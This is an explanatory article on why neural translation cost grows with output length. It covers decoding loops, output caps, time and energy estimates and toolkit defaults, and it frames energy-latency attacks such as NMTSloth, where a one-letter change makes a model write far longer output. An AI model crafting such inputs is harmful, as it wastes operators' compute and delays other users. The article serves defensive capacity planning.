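# Why the cost of neural machine translation depends on output length, and how that can be attacked

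## How a translation model writes its output and decides to stop

Neural machine translation is the automatic translation of text by a neural network trained on pairs of sentences in two languages. Most such systems write the translation piece by piece and stop when the network predicts that the text has ended, so neither the length of the output nor the time it takes is fixed in advance. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) showed in *NMTSloth* how much that time can vary. They sent two German sentences to a public German-English model through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts such models. The second sentence was the same as the first except for a "b" inserted into the word "Genäckstück". The first request took 0.876 seconds and the second 20.382 seconds, about 23 times as long.

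The model, opus-mt-de-en, was widely used. Developers downloaded it about 130,000 times in January 2022, and *LLMEffiChecker*, a later extension of the same work by Feng, Han and colleagues, reports 717,082 downloads in February 2024. The example is weak evidence, though, because it is a single pair of timings chosen as an illustration, and on a hosted service the network and server load can also affect the timing. The supposedly normal sentence also already contained a misspelling, since "Genäckstück" is not a German word (presumably "Gepäckstück", a piece of luggage, was meant). Still, nineteen extra seconds are hard to attribute to the network. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the added letter made the model go on writing for much longer.

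### Tokens

A translation model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Early neural models typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and needed a separate dictionary for anything outside it. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, got rid of the dictionary by splitting rare words into smaller units. Their method, byte pair encoding, starts with single characters and merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text into a new symbol, repeating this a chosen number of times. Frequent words end up as one symbol, while rare words stay in pieces. In the paper's toy example, merges learned from the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" split the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er".

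The method can handle any word, but a small spelling change can increase the number of tokens. *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* (Salesky, Etter and Post, 2021) shows a vocabulary in which "language" is one token but the misspelling "langauge" becomes four: "la", "ng", "au" and "ge". Replacing one "l" in "really" with the digit 1 turns one token into five. According to *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of methods for splitting text, such errors tend to do more harm to methods that keep whole words together than to those that use smaller pieces throughout.

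Helsinki-NLP, which made the model in the example, lists the subword splitter SentencePiece among the preparation steps for its English-German sister model, so the added "b" probably changed several source tokens at once. Reading a few more tokens cannot account for nineteen seconds. But *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024) points out that a small change to the source text (a perturbation) can give the model an input quite unlike the original. The output can then differ as well.

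### The encoder and the decoder

A typical translation model has two parts. The encoder reads the whole source sentence once and turns it into numerical vectors, which the decoder uses to write the translation. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the Transformer, now the dominant network design. The Transformer's decoder produces one token at a time, taking the tokens it has already produced as additional input. This process is called autoregressive decoding. Each run of the decoder produces one token and is called a decoder step.

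Write the source as $X = (x_1, \dots, x_m)$ and the output as $Y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$. The model assigns the output a probability, which Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, gives as a product over the output tokens:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, X)$$

Each factor comes from one decoder step. At step $t$, the decoder assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the source and the tokens written so far, and the factor is the probability of the token at position $t$. The output ends when the model predicts the end token (EOS). EOS is part of the vocabulary, so the model can predict it instead of another token at any step. In a finished translation, EOS is the last token, $y_n$, and its probability is the last factor.

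The source length $m$ is fixed as soon as the text arrives. The formula has no separate term for the output length $n$, which is the number of factors accumulated when the end token appears.

Translation time grows with $n$. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017) timed single sentences and found that an autoregressive model's delay rises linearly with output length, while a model that writes all its tokens in parallel took nearly constant time for sentences of typical length. Parallel writing would remove much of this dependence on length, but it has not replaced autoregressive decoding. Stap still describes beam search, which works token by token, as predominant in production.

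### The decoding loop and its two exits

In its simplest form the procedure is short:

```
H = encoder(source)                  # runs once
output = empty list
repeat at most CAP times:            # exit 2: the output cap
    p = decoder(H, output)           # one decoder step
    next = most probable token in p
    if next is the end token:
        stop                         # exit 1: the end token
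    add next to output
return output
```

The loop ends when either of the two stopping conditions is met. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) describes the same two conditions as normal practice for language models in general. Today's common large language models have no separate encoder, but they write their output in the same loop.

Translation stops when the model predicts an end token, a prediction that depends on the source text, or when the output reaches a cap set in a configuration file. For opus-mt-de-en, the cap was 512 tokens when Chen and colleagues looked. They explain such high values as a guard against a system hanging in an endless loop, which is a different purpose from limiting the computation for an ordinary request.

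A source-relative cap limits the output to a multiple of the source length. The production system described in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) could fall back on a maximum of twice the source length, and the beam search in *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) uses an adjustable multiple. With a factor of two, a 12-token source allows at most 24 output tokens, far fewer than a constant cap of 512.

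Programmers can also write the loop so that it keeps running after the model produces the end token. In *NLP From Scratch*, a tutorial for the software library PyTorch, Robertson (2017) now has the decoder always run the maximum number of steps, then cuts the text at the end token. With the tutorial's maximum of ten steps, this wastes little computation. In a service with a cap of 512, every request would take as much computation as the worst one, so an attacker would gain nothing from longer outputs. Practical systems check for the end token as they generate the text, which reduces the computation for ordinary requests but also makes it depend on the text that users send.

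### One short sentence, step by step

Robertson's tutorial uses the French sentence "Je ne suis pas le chat noir" ("I am not the black cat"). If we treat each word as one token and leave out the full stop, the decoder proceeds as follows.

| Decoder step | Written so far | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing) | I |
| 2 | I | am |
| 3 | I am | not |
| 4 | I am not | the |
| 5 | I am not the | black |
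| 6 | I am not the black | cat |
| 7 | I am not the black cat | end token |

Six words take seven steps, because the end token needs its own step. (A diagram by Chen and colleagues shows the same pattern in a smaller case, with four steps for "I Like Reading".) The French sentence has seven words and the English has six, because "ne ... pas" becomes "not", so counting the source words does not give the length of the translation. A developer can estimate from training data how long translations of seven-word sentences usually are, but nothing in the loop forces a given translation to match that average.

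Up to step 6, the system stores nothing to indicate that the output will end at step 7. It chooses the end token at step 7 because that token has the highest probability after "I am not the black cat". If a comma had been slightly more probable, the system would have added the comma and chosen again at step 8, based on the longer text. A translation that continues past its natural stopping point may end a few words later, or it may run on until it reaches the cap.

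The output length is known only at run time, but it can be deterministic. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing When to Stop*, define the output length $\ell(x)$ of an input $x$ as the first step at which the most probable token is the end token. Under this rule, the same model with the same settings gives the same length for the same input. An attacker who has found a source text with a very long output can therefore send it again and expect the same result.

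### Greedy decoding and beam search

The pseudocode uses greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step and never revises the choice. This is fast, but it can miss the most probable full translation. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.55 or B with probability 0.45, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a translation of probability 0.275, although starting with B would have given 0.405.

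Beam search keeps several candidate translations at once. At each step it extends every candidate with every possible next token, scores the results, and keeps the best $k$. At the end it returns the highest-scoring candidate. In the example above, $k = 2$ would have been enough to find the better sequence. Stap puts the usual number of candidates at 4 to 10. The change log of Helsinki-NLP's *opus-mt-de-en* (2020) records a beam size of 4 from January 2021, a year before the one-letter example was published.

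When a system considers several candidate translations at once, a candidate is complete when it reaches an end token, but the others may continue. Google's 2016 system discarded weak candidates, so its search stopped soon after it completed a sufficiently good translation. Without that pruning, the search continued to the maximum length.

Beam search on raw probabilities tends to favour short outputs because each further token multiplies the score by another probability below one, as the tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) explains. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give 0.107, and twenty give 0.012. A widely used correction divides the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens, which gives both candidates the same score. Developers introduced it because translations were coming out too short, but it also removes a penalty on overlong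 candidates. Greedy decoding never had that penalty, since it compares only single next tokens, not whole outputs.

### Attacks on availability, and what an attacker needs to know

Most research on misspelled or manipulated source text concerns wrong translations. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017) found that even small amounts of noise substantially reduce quality. In an example from Salesky and colleagues, they replaced some letters with digits in a French sentence about a 70-year-old man who would like a new hip. A conventional model returned "A 75-year-old man wants a third new hip", followed by nonsense about golf. This translation is badly wrong, but it is about as long as a correct one, so it would cost the operator about the same.

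In its classification of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes integrity violations, which make a system produce wrong results, from availability breakdowns, which disrupt other people's timely and reliable access to it. An availability attack therefore makes a system slow, costly or unreachable, whether or not its answers are wrong. NIST lists as one type "energy-latency attacks", which increase a model's energy consumption or response time. Wang and colleagues warned in 2019 that a cloud translation service could waste computation on inputs that induce long outputs.

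Testing a translation model for mistranslations reveals little about whether an input can slow it down. Chen and colleagues ran four existing methods for finding mistranslations alongside their own and report that the inputs from those four did not slow the models down. An operator who has checked that a model copes with typing errors therefore still doesn't know whether a typing error can make it produce a much longer output. A customer could also trigger such an output by accident, which would be a reliability fault rather than an attack.

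How easily someone can find such an input depends on their access to the model. White-box access means access to the model's parameters, the numbers training produced. Black-box access means a person can only send text and see the responses. NIST defines white-box access a little more strictly, requiring knowledge of the training data as well, and includes a range of "gray-box" cases in between. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, sorts attacks on running models into the same two categories. Chen and colleagues worked with white-box access, and Feng and colleagues added a black-box method.

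An attacker can prepare an attack on a translation service without access to the service's own copy of the model. Anyone can download opus-mt-de-en, search on their own computer for as long as they like for a sentence that takes a lot of computation to translate, and then submit it to a service they believe runs the same model. The service receives only that one request, which is of ordinary size.

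Someone who controls only a short source text cannot change the model, the output cap or the number of candidates in the beam. They can influence the number of decoder steps, which lies somewhere between the step where the end token would normally appear and the output cap. The time and energy those steps take depend on the work done in each one.

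## Estimating the time and energy of one translation

The time for one translation is the encoder's time for the source plus the time of all the decoder steps. For a source of $m$ tokens and an output of $n$ tokens, counting the end token, this gives

$$T(m,n) = T_{\text{enc}}(m) + \sum_{t=1}^{n} \bigl[a + b\,(m + t - 1)\bigr]$$

The constant $a$ is the part of a decoder step that takes the same time however long the texts are. At step $t$ the decoder also looks back at the $m$ source tokens and the $t-1$ tokens it has already written, and $b$ is the extra time for each of them. Adding up the steps gives

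$$T(m,n) = T_{\text{enc}}(m) + a\,n + b\,m\,n + b\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The last term grows with the square of the output length. In practice, $b$ is so much smaller than $a$ that the total grows almost linearly with $n$, at least for outputs of a few hundred tokens.

### Why the total is close to linear

*SweetSpot* (Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) counts the multiplications and additions that a Transformer needs. A Transformer is a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. If each token is a vector of $d$ numbers, one layer needs about $24d^2$ operations for a new token, plus $4d$ operations for every token it attends to. The $24d^2$ term corresponds to $a$ and the $4d$ term to $b$.

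Their count applies to language models without a separate encoder. Each layer of a translation decoder has a second attention part, which looks at the source and raises the fixed amount to $28d^2$ by the same count. Kasai, Pappas and colleagues (2020) ran the translation experiments in *Deep Encoder, Shallow Decoder* on Transformers of the standard base size, with $d = 512$. At that width, the growing part equals the fixed part only when a step looks back at 3,584 tokens. With a 20-token source and a 512-token output, the average step looks back at about 276 tokens, so the growing part adds roughly 8% to the decoder's arithmetic. This is an overestimate, because the count leaves out the scoring of the whole vocabulary at each step, which also belongs to the fixed part.

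Timings also suggest that generation time grows roughly linearly with output length. In *The Real Cost of Context*, Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026) timed a Mistral language model through its maker's commercial interface, with inputs of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens and outputs of 500 to 2,000. Each output token took 6.71 milliseconds, and an input of 10,000 tokens increased that by less than 2%. They also tested a term for the square of the output length but dropped it as statistically insignificant. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) conclude that attackers increase latency by adding steps, since the steps themselves hardly become slower.

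### The key-value cache

The formula assumes that the decoder keeps some of its intermediate results. In attention, every token has a key vector and a value vector. The decoder compares a query vector for the newest token with the keys of the earlier tokens, and uses the results to weight their values. Because no token attends to later ones, adding a token does not change the keys and values of the tokens before it, so the decoder can store them in memory, called the key-value cache, and reuse them. It also computes the keys and values for the source tokens once and reuses them.

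Without the cache, each step would have to process all the earlier output tokens again, so step $t$ would process $t$ tokens instead of one, and $n$ steps would process $n(n+1)/2$ in total. An output of 20 tokens would require processing 210 tokens, and an output of 512 would require 131,328. This work would therefore grow about 625-fold between those two lengths, compared with about 26-fold with a cache. The attention part would grow faster still, with the cube of the output length. The elapsed time would rise less steeply than the work, because a GPU can process the repeated tokens within one step in parallel. Still, if timings curve sharply upwards with output length, an operator should first check whether the cache is switched on.

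The cache saves time but takes up memory, and it grows with every token. *Beyond Decoder-only* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the language model Llama3-8B ran out of memory under an 80 GB limit when it translated 24 texts of 300 to 400 source tokens at once. The paper's own system, which pairs a large language model as encoder with a small translation decoder, needs a cache a quarter as large and still ran normally.

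### Parallel reading and serial writing

A source token and an output token need about the same arithmetic but take very different amounts of time. A source token takes $24d^2$ operations in each encoder layer, and its keys and values take another $4d^2$ in each decoder layer. If the encoder and decoder have the same number of layers, the total is $28d^2$ per pair of layers, the same as for an output token.

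One reason the cost depends on output length is that the decoder must choose each token before it can start on the next, whereas the encoder can process all the source tokens at once. *Syntactically Supervised Transformers for Faster Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows that this limit comes from how the decoder is used, not from its design. During training, the decoder can process every position in parallel because the correct translation is already available, which is not the case when it translates a new sentence.

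The other reason is memory traffic. A GPU has to fetch a weight (one of the model's parameters) from memory before it can multiply by it. The encoder can fetch each weight once and apply it to all the source tokens, but the decoder has to fetch all its weights again at every step to produce one new token. In the count by Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues, a layer reads about $10d^2$ weights for an entire input and the same number again for each output token. *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains that reading the input is therefore limited by the speed of arithmetic, and writing the output by the speed of memory.

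*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports timings that show this for Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, on a single A100 GPU. The model also reads its whole input in one parallel pass. It read a 64-token input in 46 milliseconds and then needed about 45 milliseconds for each token it wrote, so reading 64 tokens took about as long as writing one. Reading a 4,096-token input took 1.24 seconds. Subtracting that from the total time again leaves about 45 milliseconds per output token, although each step had far more text to attend to.

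### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the encoder takes 15 milliseconds for a 20-token source and each decoder step takes 10 milliseconds. Suppose also that the growing term is zero and that the encoder's time doubles when the source length doubles, which is the worst case for short texts.

| Source tokens | Output tokens | Encoder | Decoder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 15 ms | 200 ms | 215 ms |
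| 40 | 20 | 30 ms | 200 ms | 230 ms |
| 20 | 40 | 15 ms | 400 ms | 415 ms |
| 20 | 512 | 15 ms | 5,120 ms | 5,135 ms |

Doubling only the source length adds 7% to the time, while doubling only the output length adds 93%. Lengthening the output from 20 to 512 tokens, a factor of 25.6, raises the time from 0.2 to 5.1 seconds, a factor of about 24. The time grows slightly less than the output because the encoder's 15 milliseconds stay fixed. Including the growing term at the 8% estimated above would add 0.4 seconds.

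An operator can replace these invented values with measured ones. Chen, Chiaro and colleagues (2022) did this in *C-NMT* to decide whether a small local device or a cloud server should translate a given sentence. They ran 10,000 translations on each machine and fitted a simpler version of the formula, in which time is a constant plus a multiple of the source length and a multiple of the output length. For MarianMT, the model type that includes opus-mt-de-en, a straight line in output length fitted the times very well on a small Jetson board ($R^2 = 0.99$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and fairly well on a Titan XP, a faster GPU ($R^2 = 0.85$).

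Ordinary translations rarely run to several hundred tokens, so a line fitted to ordinary traffic has almost no data on the long outputs that take the most time and energy. Krupp and colleagues got outputs of exact lengths by prompting for a long text and stopping the model at a set maximum. With a translation model, a tester can instead block the end token and time the decoder at, for example, 50, 200 and 512 tokens.

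### From time to energy

Energy is power multiplied by time, and the power is not constant. According to *The Cost of Context*, a GPU draws a lot of power while the model reads but finishes quickly, and draws less while it writes but continues for many steps. The gap between source and output tokens is therefore smaller in energy than in time. In the tests that Krupp and colleagues ran on two H200 GPUs of their own, an output token took about 530 times as long as an input token but used about 160 times as much energy. (These ratios leave out the part of the reading cost that grows with the square of the input, which matters only for very long inputs.)

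An output token used about 2 joules in those tests. Wang, Xiao and colleagues found 1.72 joules per token on a single A100, with energy rising almost exactly linearly with output length. At their rate, 20 tokens take 34 joules and 512 tokens take about 880, enough to run a 10-watt lamp for a minute and a half. Both per-token figures cover only the GPUs, and the 1.72-joule figure also excludes the GPU's idle power, so the whole machine uses more.

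Dedicated translation models are usually much smaller than these language models and need less energy per token. Wang, Xiao and colleagues found that energy rises nearly in proportion to model size, and their fitted line gives about 0.2 joules per token for a model with half a billion parameters. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes machine-translating training text into 36 languages, reports a similar effect among translation models. Translating one batch of text took about 12 kilowatt-hours with base-size Transformers and roughly twice as much with the larger standard size.

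### How far the source length matters

For a single request with a source of fixed size, the delay depends almost entirely on the output. Chen, Chiaro and colleagues found that on a GPU the encoder's time was roughly constant for sources under 100 tokens, so almost all the variation in time came from the decoder.

The total number of operations depends on source length as well as output length. The source accounts for nearly half of the operations when the source and output are equally long and the encoder and decoder have the same number of layers. It takes a smaller share of the time on a GPU, which processes the source tokens in parallel. That share will be larger on a processor that can do less in parallel.

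Long documents are another exception, because every source token in the encoder attends to every other, so part of the encoder's arithmetic grows with the square of the input length. For a base-size Transformer, that part equals the rest of the encoder's arithmetic at about 3,000 tokens. Krupp and colleagues' fitted formula gives 4.5 seconds to read 100,000 tokens and 4.0 seconds to then write 500. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that writing used most of the energy except in a task with 4,000 to 8,000 input tokens and at most ten output tokens.

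For moderately long inputs, it is less clear when reading starts to take longer than writing. Wang, Xiao and colleagues report that this happened at about 2,000 input tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters and a 128-token output. Yet in their energy tests, raising the input from 16 to 2,048 tokens barely changed the energy used for a 256-token output. The two results are unlikely to come from the same settings, because reading would then take at least a third of the time for the 256-token output, and that should show in the energy. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the input would have to be much longer before reading took more time than writing, since reading 4,096 tokens took 1.24 seconds and writing 128 took 5.7 seconds.

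Most of these cases resemble summarising or answering questions about a document, where a model reads a lot and writes little, whereas a translation is usually about as long as its source. Even with an input of 10,000 tokens and an output of only 2,000, the formula by Krupp and colleagues gives 0.2 seconds for reading and 13.7 seconds for writing. The exception matters more for translators built on large language models, which may have to read long instructions along with the source.

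Source length also affects time and energy indirectly, because long sources normally produce long outputs. Chen, Chiaro and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts average output length from source length, with $R^2 = 0.99$ for all three language pairs they tried. The slope depends on the languages, since English translations tend to be shorter than their French sources, and Chinese translations shorter than their English ones. For everyday capacity planning, an operator can therefore estimate the time and energy a request will take from its source length alone.

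However, that excellent fit describes averages, and Chen, Chiaro and colleagues removed outliers such as wrongly matched sentence pairs before fitting it. Individual translations vary around the line, which affected their scheduler. With the Transformer, its total time was 9 to 10% above that of a perfect scheduler that always picked the faster machine, compared with about 1% or less for two older models. They attribute this to the Transformer's heavier dependence on output length, which isn't known in advance. An attacker looks for the inputs that such a prediction gets most wrong.

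### What lowers the cost per token

Developers have several ways to reduce the time and energy of a decoder step or to produce more output with each step. These lower the slope $a$, some of them greatly, but a translation with 25 times as many tokens still needs far more time and energy than a normal one.

The simplest way to speed up translation is to give the decoder fewer layers. Kasai and colleagues found that a model with twelve encoder layers and one decoder layer was more than 2.5 times as fast on single sentences as a model with six of each, at similar quality. In 2025, Luo and colleagues found that going from 8 to 16 decoder layers cut their system's speed by 39%, while extra encoder layers made little difference. In the worked example, a deep encoder taking 30 milliseconds and a shallow decoder taking 3 milliseconds a step would reduce the time for the 20-token translation to 90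 milliseconds and for the 512-token one to about 1.6 seconds. The long translation would be much faster than before, but would still take about 17 times as long as the short one.

Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, so each step fetches less data from memory. Gowda, Gaido and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression*, measured compressed versions of the language model Gemma 3 12B on translation, all on the same kind of GPU. The uncompressed model translated 735 characters a second. Microsoft's entry, with 8-bit weights, translated 5,591 with practically the same estimated quality. Quantisation does not account for all of that gain, however. The organisers' own 8-bit baseline translated 393 characters a second, slower than the uncompressed model, and their 4-bit baseline translated 800. Both baselines and the uncompressed model ran on general-purpose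 software, while Microsoft wrote its own engine to run the model.

Beam search, by contrast, multiplies the arithmetic and the cache by $k$, the number of candidates it keeps. The time usually rises by less, because the weights are read once for all the candidates. The compression task offers a rough comparison, with a similar kind of extra decoding but not beam search itself. When Microsoft's 8-bit system generated four translations and used a second model to pick the best, its speed fell by more than half, from 5,591 to 2,408 characters a second. Another team's system, which generated several translations and chose the one closest to the others, fell to about a fifth of its normal speed.

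Batching applies the same principle to different requests by writing the next token for many sentences in one step. In large batches, *MultiSynt/MT* reports about 1,000 output tokens per second on each GPU for the translation model Tower+ 9B, and about 400 for the 72-billion version. That is 1 and 2.5 milliseconds of GPU time per token, far below the 45 milliseconds that Qwen2.5-32B needed when it served a single request. However, an individual user does not get the translation that much sooner. Wang, Xiao and colleagues found that larger batches made each request slower, and that beyond a certain size they added little to the total output. Each sentence still needs its own $n$ steps, and how a very long one affects the others in its batch depends on how the service schedules them.

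Batching may also make the growing term more important. In *SweetSpot*, Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues included a term for the square of the output length in their energy formula, and predicted the energy of models with 1 to 9 billion parameters with an average error of 1.79%. Krupp and colleagues found no use for such a term. A likely explanation is that *SweetSpot* tested 1,000 requests at maximum throughput, whereas Krupp and colleagues used batches of at most 16 on their own machines. Requests in a batch share the weights, but each has its own cache, so caches make up more of the memory traffic in a large batch. An operator who runs large batches should therefore measure long outputs directly rather than extrapolate linearly from short ones.

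In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one parallel pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. If it keeps three tokens per pass on average, it needs about a third as many passes. The number of passes still rises with the length of the output. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so the saving might be larger when an output runs on by repeating itself. Luo and colleagues expect speculative decoding to combine well with their small decoder.

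Together, such methods can make a translation system very fast. *Neural Machine Translation Speed* reports the results of the English-to-German efficiency task at the 2021 Conference on Machine Translation. When given one sentence at a time, the best systems for their quality took 16.85 milliseconds or less per sentence. If a typical sentence had 20 to 30 tokens, that is less than a millisecond per token, and an output of 512 tokens would take only 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. Lengthening the output by the same factor would therefore cause a barely noticeable delay on one of these systems, compared with several seconds on the system in the worked example.

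### Translation that fixes its length in advance

Non-autoregressive translation generates all the output tokens in parallel, so none has to wait for the one before it, but the model must first determine how many tokens to generate. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* reports a delay about a tenth as long as that of an autoregressive model of the same size.

This method hurts quality because tokens chosen at the same time cannot take one another into account. Later systems therefore revise their draft in several rounds. One system that Kasai and colleagues tested tries five candidate lengths in parallel and revises each draft four or ten times. With four rounds, it translated single sentences 3.5 to 3.8 times as fast as the standard autoregressive model. In the largest batches the GPU could hold, however, it ran at a fifth of that model's speed, because every round processes the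 whole text again and cannot use a cache of earlier tokens. From English to French, it scored 40.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. The autoregressive model with one decoder layer scored 42.0, avoiding the loss in quality while still running 2.8 times as fast as the standard model.

The organisers of the 2021 efficiency task added the one-sentence-at-a-time test partly to attract non-autoregressive systems, whose developers they accused of using weak baselines to claim speedups. According to *Neural Machine Translation Speed*, every system entered in the test was autoregressive. Some models compromise between the two approaches. The syntactically supervised Transformer from 2019 predicts a short series of phrase types one at a time and then generates all the words at once, which shortens the serial part without removing it.

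A non-autoregressive model appeals to an operator worried about long outputs mainly because it has no end token that an attacker could delay. A manipulated source might still make the model predict too great a length, which would increase the arithmetic and energy even if the translation took hardly any longer. But the model predicts the length before generating the translation, so the service can first check that length against a limit and reject the request if it is too long.

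## Calculating how much longer an output could become

An operator can work out the most that an attacker could gain without testing a single manipulated sentence. The calculation needs only the output cap and the normal output length, which is the number of tokens the model writes for the unchanged source. Dividing one by the other gives the headroom:

$$\text{headroom} = \frac{\text{output cap}}{\text{normal output length}}$$

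Headroom limits the lengthening factor $n'/n$, where $n$ is the normal output length and $n'$ is the output length for the changed source. The decoding loop stops at or before the cap $C$ for any source text, so $n' \le C$ and therefore $n'/n \le C/n$. This bound holds for any model, language or method of finding the change, including methods not yet invented.

With a cap of 512 tokens and a normal output of 20, the headroom is 25.6, meaning the output could become 25.6 times as long. With a cap of 200 and a normal output of 45, the headroom is 4.4. At the speeds assumed in the earlier worked example, the second translation could take 2.0 seconds instead of just under 0.5.

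The one-letter German example fits this pattern. If the output for the changed sentence reached that model's cap of 512 tokens, the 23-fold delay implies a normal translation of roughly 20 tokens, which is plausible for one sentence. But headroom is only an upper limit, and tests are needed to show how close real attacks come to it.

### Which limit to put in the formula

A service may have several limits, and the lowest one applies. Gu and colleagues list the configured number of tokens, the longest text the model can handle and the permitted running time. Dividing a time limit by the time per decoder step converts it into tokens. At 10 milliseconds per step, a two-second limit allows about 200 tokens, which would reduce the headroom in the first case from 25.6 to about 10.

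The formula should include only limits that stop the decoder. If a web server times out after two seconds but the model keeps generating, the user sees an error and the operator still pays for 512 steps of computation.

With beam search, the length of a normal translation can understate the number of decoder steps, because the search can continue after it has completed the translation it will return. Hugging Face's *Generation*, the documentation for the Transformers software library, describes three stopping rules. The strictest ends the search once there are as many complete candidates as the beam is wide, and the loosest continues until no better candidate is possible. If a 20-token translation normally takes 30 steps, the cap of 512 allows about 17 times as many steps, rather than the 25.6 times calculated from the translation's length. Decoder steps are the better number to use where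 the software reports them.

### The caps on public models

In early 2022, Chen and colleagues looked at 1,455 public translation models on Hugging Face and collected 1,438 configuration files. Of these, 1,400 set a maximum length, and 1,370 of those (97.86%) put it between 500 and 600 tokens. The limits ranged from 20 to 1,024 tokens. None of the files set a time limit, mainly because a suitable value depends on the hardware, according to Chen and colleagues.

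The caps of the 1,370 models were probably not all chosen separately. Eight of the ten most downloaded models came from Helsinki-NLP, and all eight had a cap of 512. The other two were versions of Google's T5, with a cap of 300, and they accounted for about 28% of the downloads of all the surveyed models that January. Models with caps of 500 or more therefore made up a smaller share of downloads than their 97.86% share of models, though still a majority.

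A configuration file also records only the cap chosen by the model's publisher, which anyone who runs the model can change. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, two of the three models had a cap of 200. Feng and colleagues later extended the survey to 20,543 models and found that most had caps above 300, but those models included text generators of all kinds, so the count does not update the figures for translation.

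### Why developers set them so high

A cap that is too low visibly damages translations, while one that is too high makes no difference to ordinary requests, because the end token almost always comes first. In *Add the "max_length" parameter to the Generation configuration*, Hugging Face user tomsherborne reported that a translation model with 12 billion parameters had no cap of its own and fell back on the library's default of 20 tokens. It scored 15.52 BLEU on a German-English test, against 31.786 for a model a tenth of its size with a proper setting. This is one user's report on one language pair, but cutting translations off at 20 tokens would easily explain a gap of that size. Another user suggested setting the cap to 2,048.

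A fixed cap also has to allow for the longest sentence anyone will send. To show how much lengths vary, Chen and colleagues measured the translations in MultiUN, a collection of United Nations documents with 81.41 million sentence fragments in seven languages. The table gives their figures for two language pairs. A 10% quantile of 4 means a tenth of the translations have a length of 4 or less. The ratio is the length of the translation divided by the length of its source.

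| Quantile | French-English: length | French-English: ratio | Chinese-Russian: length | Chinese-Russian: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | 0.50 | – | 0.62 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.87 | 10 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 24 | 1.10 | 42 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 52 | 1.47 | 90 | 5.00 |
| Maximum | 97 | 3.00 | 180 | 13.75 |

The paper's text contradicts this table. The text gives a ratio range of 0.62 to 13.75 for French-English, but the table lists that range for Chinese-Russian and gives 0.50 to 3.00 for French-English. The table is more believable, since an English translation is seldom many times longer than its French source. Someone who relied on the text could conclude that a French-English system must allow for outputs nearly 14 times the length of the source.

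Chen and colleagues argue from these figures that a small cap is impractical, because a cap of 42 would cut off about half of the Chinese-Russian translations. A cap of 42 is impractical, but the longest translation in the table has a length of 180, so the data do not show a need for a cap of 512. Whether lowering the cap is a good defence also depends on other factors.

If these lengths are roughly token counts, a cap of 512 tokens leaves short sentences far more room to grow than long ones. For French-English, the output could grow by a factor of 128 at the 10% quantile of length, 21 at the median and 5.3 at the maximum. For Chinese-Russian, the factors are 51, 12 and 2.8.

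These values are rough because Chen and colleagues do not state a unit of length. If they counted words, the translations have more tokens than the table suggests and the headroom is smaller. The maxima also look too tidy for real data. It would be surprising if none of 13 million French-English pairs had a translation more than three times as long as its source, so the "maximum" may be a high quantile or the maximum after filtering. The 13.75 may come from wrongly matched sentences.

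### Defaults in the main toolkits

Four widely used toolkits have quite different default caps on output length. fairseq's *Command-line Tools* defines the cap as $ax + b$, where $x$ is the source length. By default $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 200, so the cap doesn't depend on source length unless the operator changes $a$. CTranslate2, an engine for running translation models quickly, has a fixed default cap of 256 output tokens and a separate limit of 1,024 input tokens, according to its developers at OpenNMT. OpenNMT's *Decoding features* explains that the output cap excludes the end token, which matters only for very short outputs.

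Of the four, only Marian has a cap that grows with the source. The options for Marian version 1.12 set the maximum output to three times the source length. Another option sets a maximum length of 1,000, but its description refers to sentences in the training data.

In version 5 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, all the settings for maximum length and time are optional. The library normally uses the values set by the model's publisher, so the defaults can differ between models. If the publisher set no maximum length, the library falls back to a limit that is still 20 tokens in its source file *configuration utils*, where the developers ask publishers in a comment to choose their own values. Version 5 also no longer supports the ready-made translation pipeline, so an operator who upgrades has to load the model directly and should then check which cap applies.

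The next table applies these defaults to a sentence with 20 source tokens and a normal output of 20 tokens, and then to one with 100 of each.

| Toolkit | Default cap | Type | Headroom, 20 tokens | Headroom, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, opus-mt-de-en as of 2022 | 512 | fixed | 25.6 | 5.1 |
| Transformers, no value from the publisher | 20 | fixed | 1 | none: output cut off |
| CTranslate2 | 256 | fixed | 12.8 | 2.6 |
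| fairseq | 200 | fixed | 10 | 2 |
| Marian | 3 × source length | source-relative | 3 | 3 |

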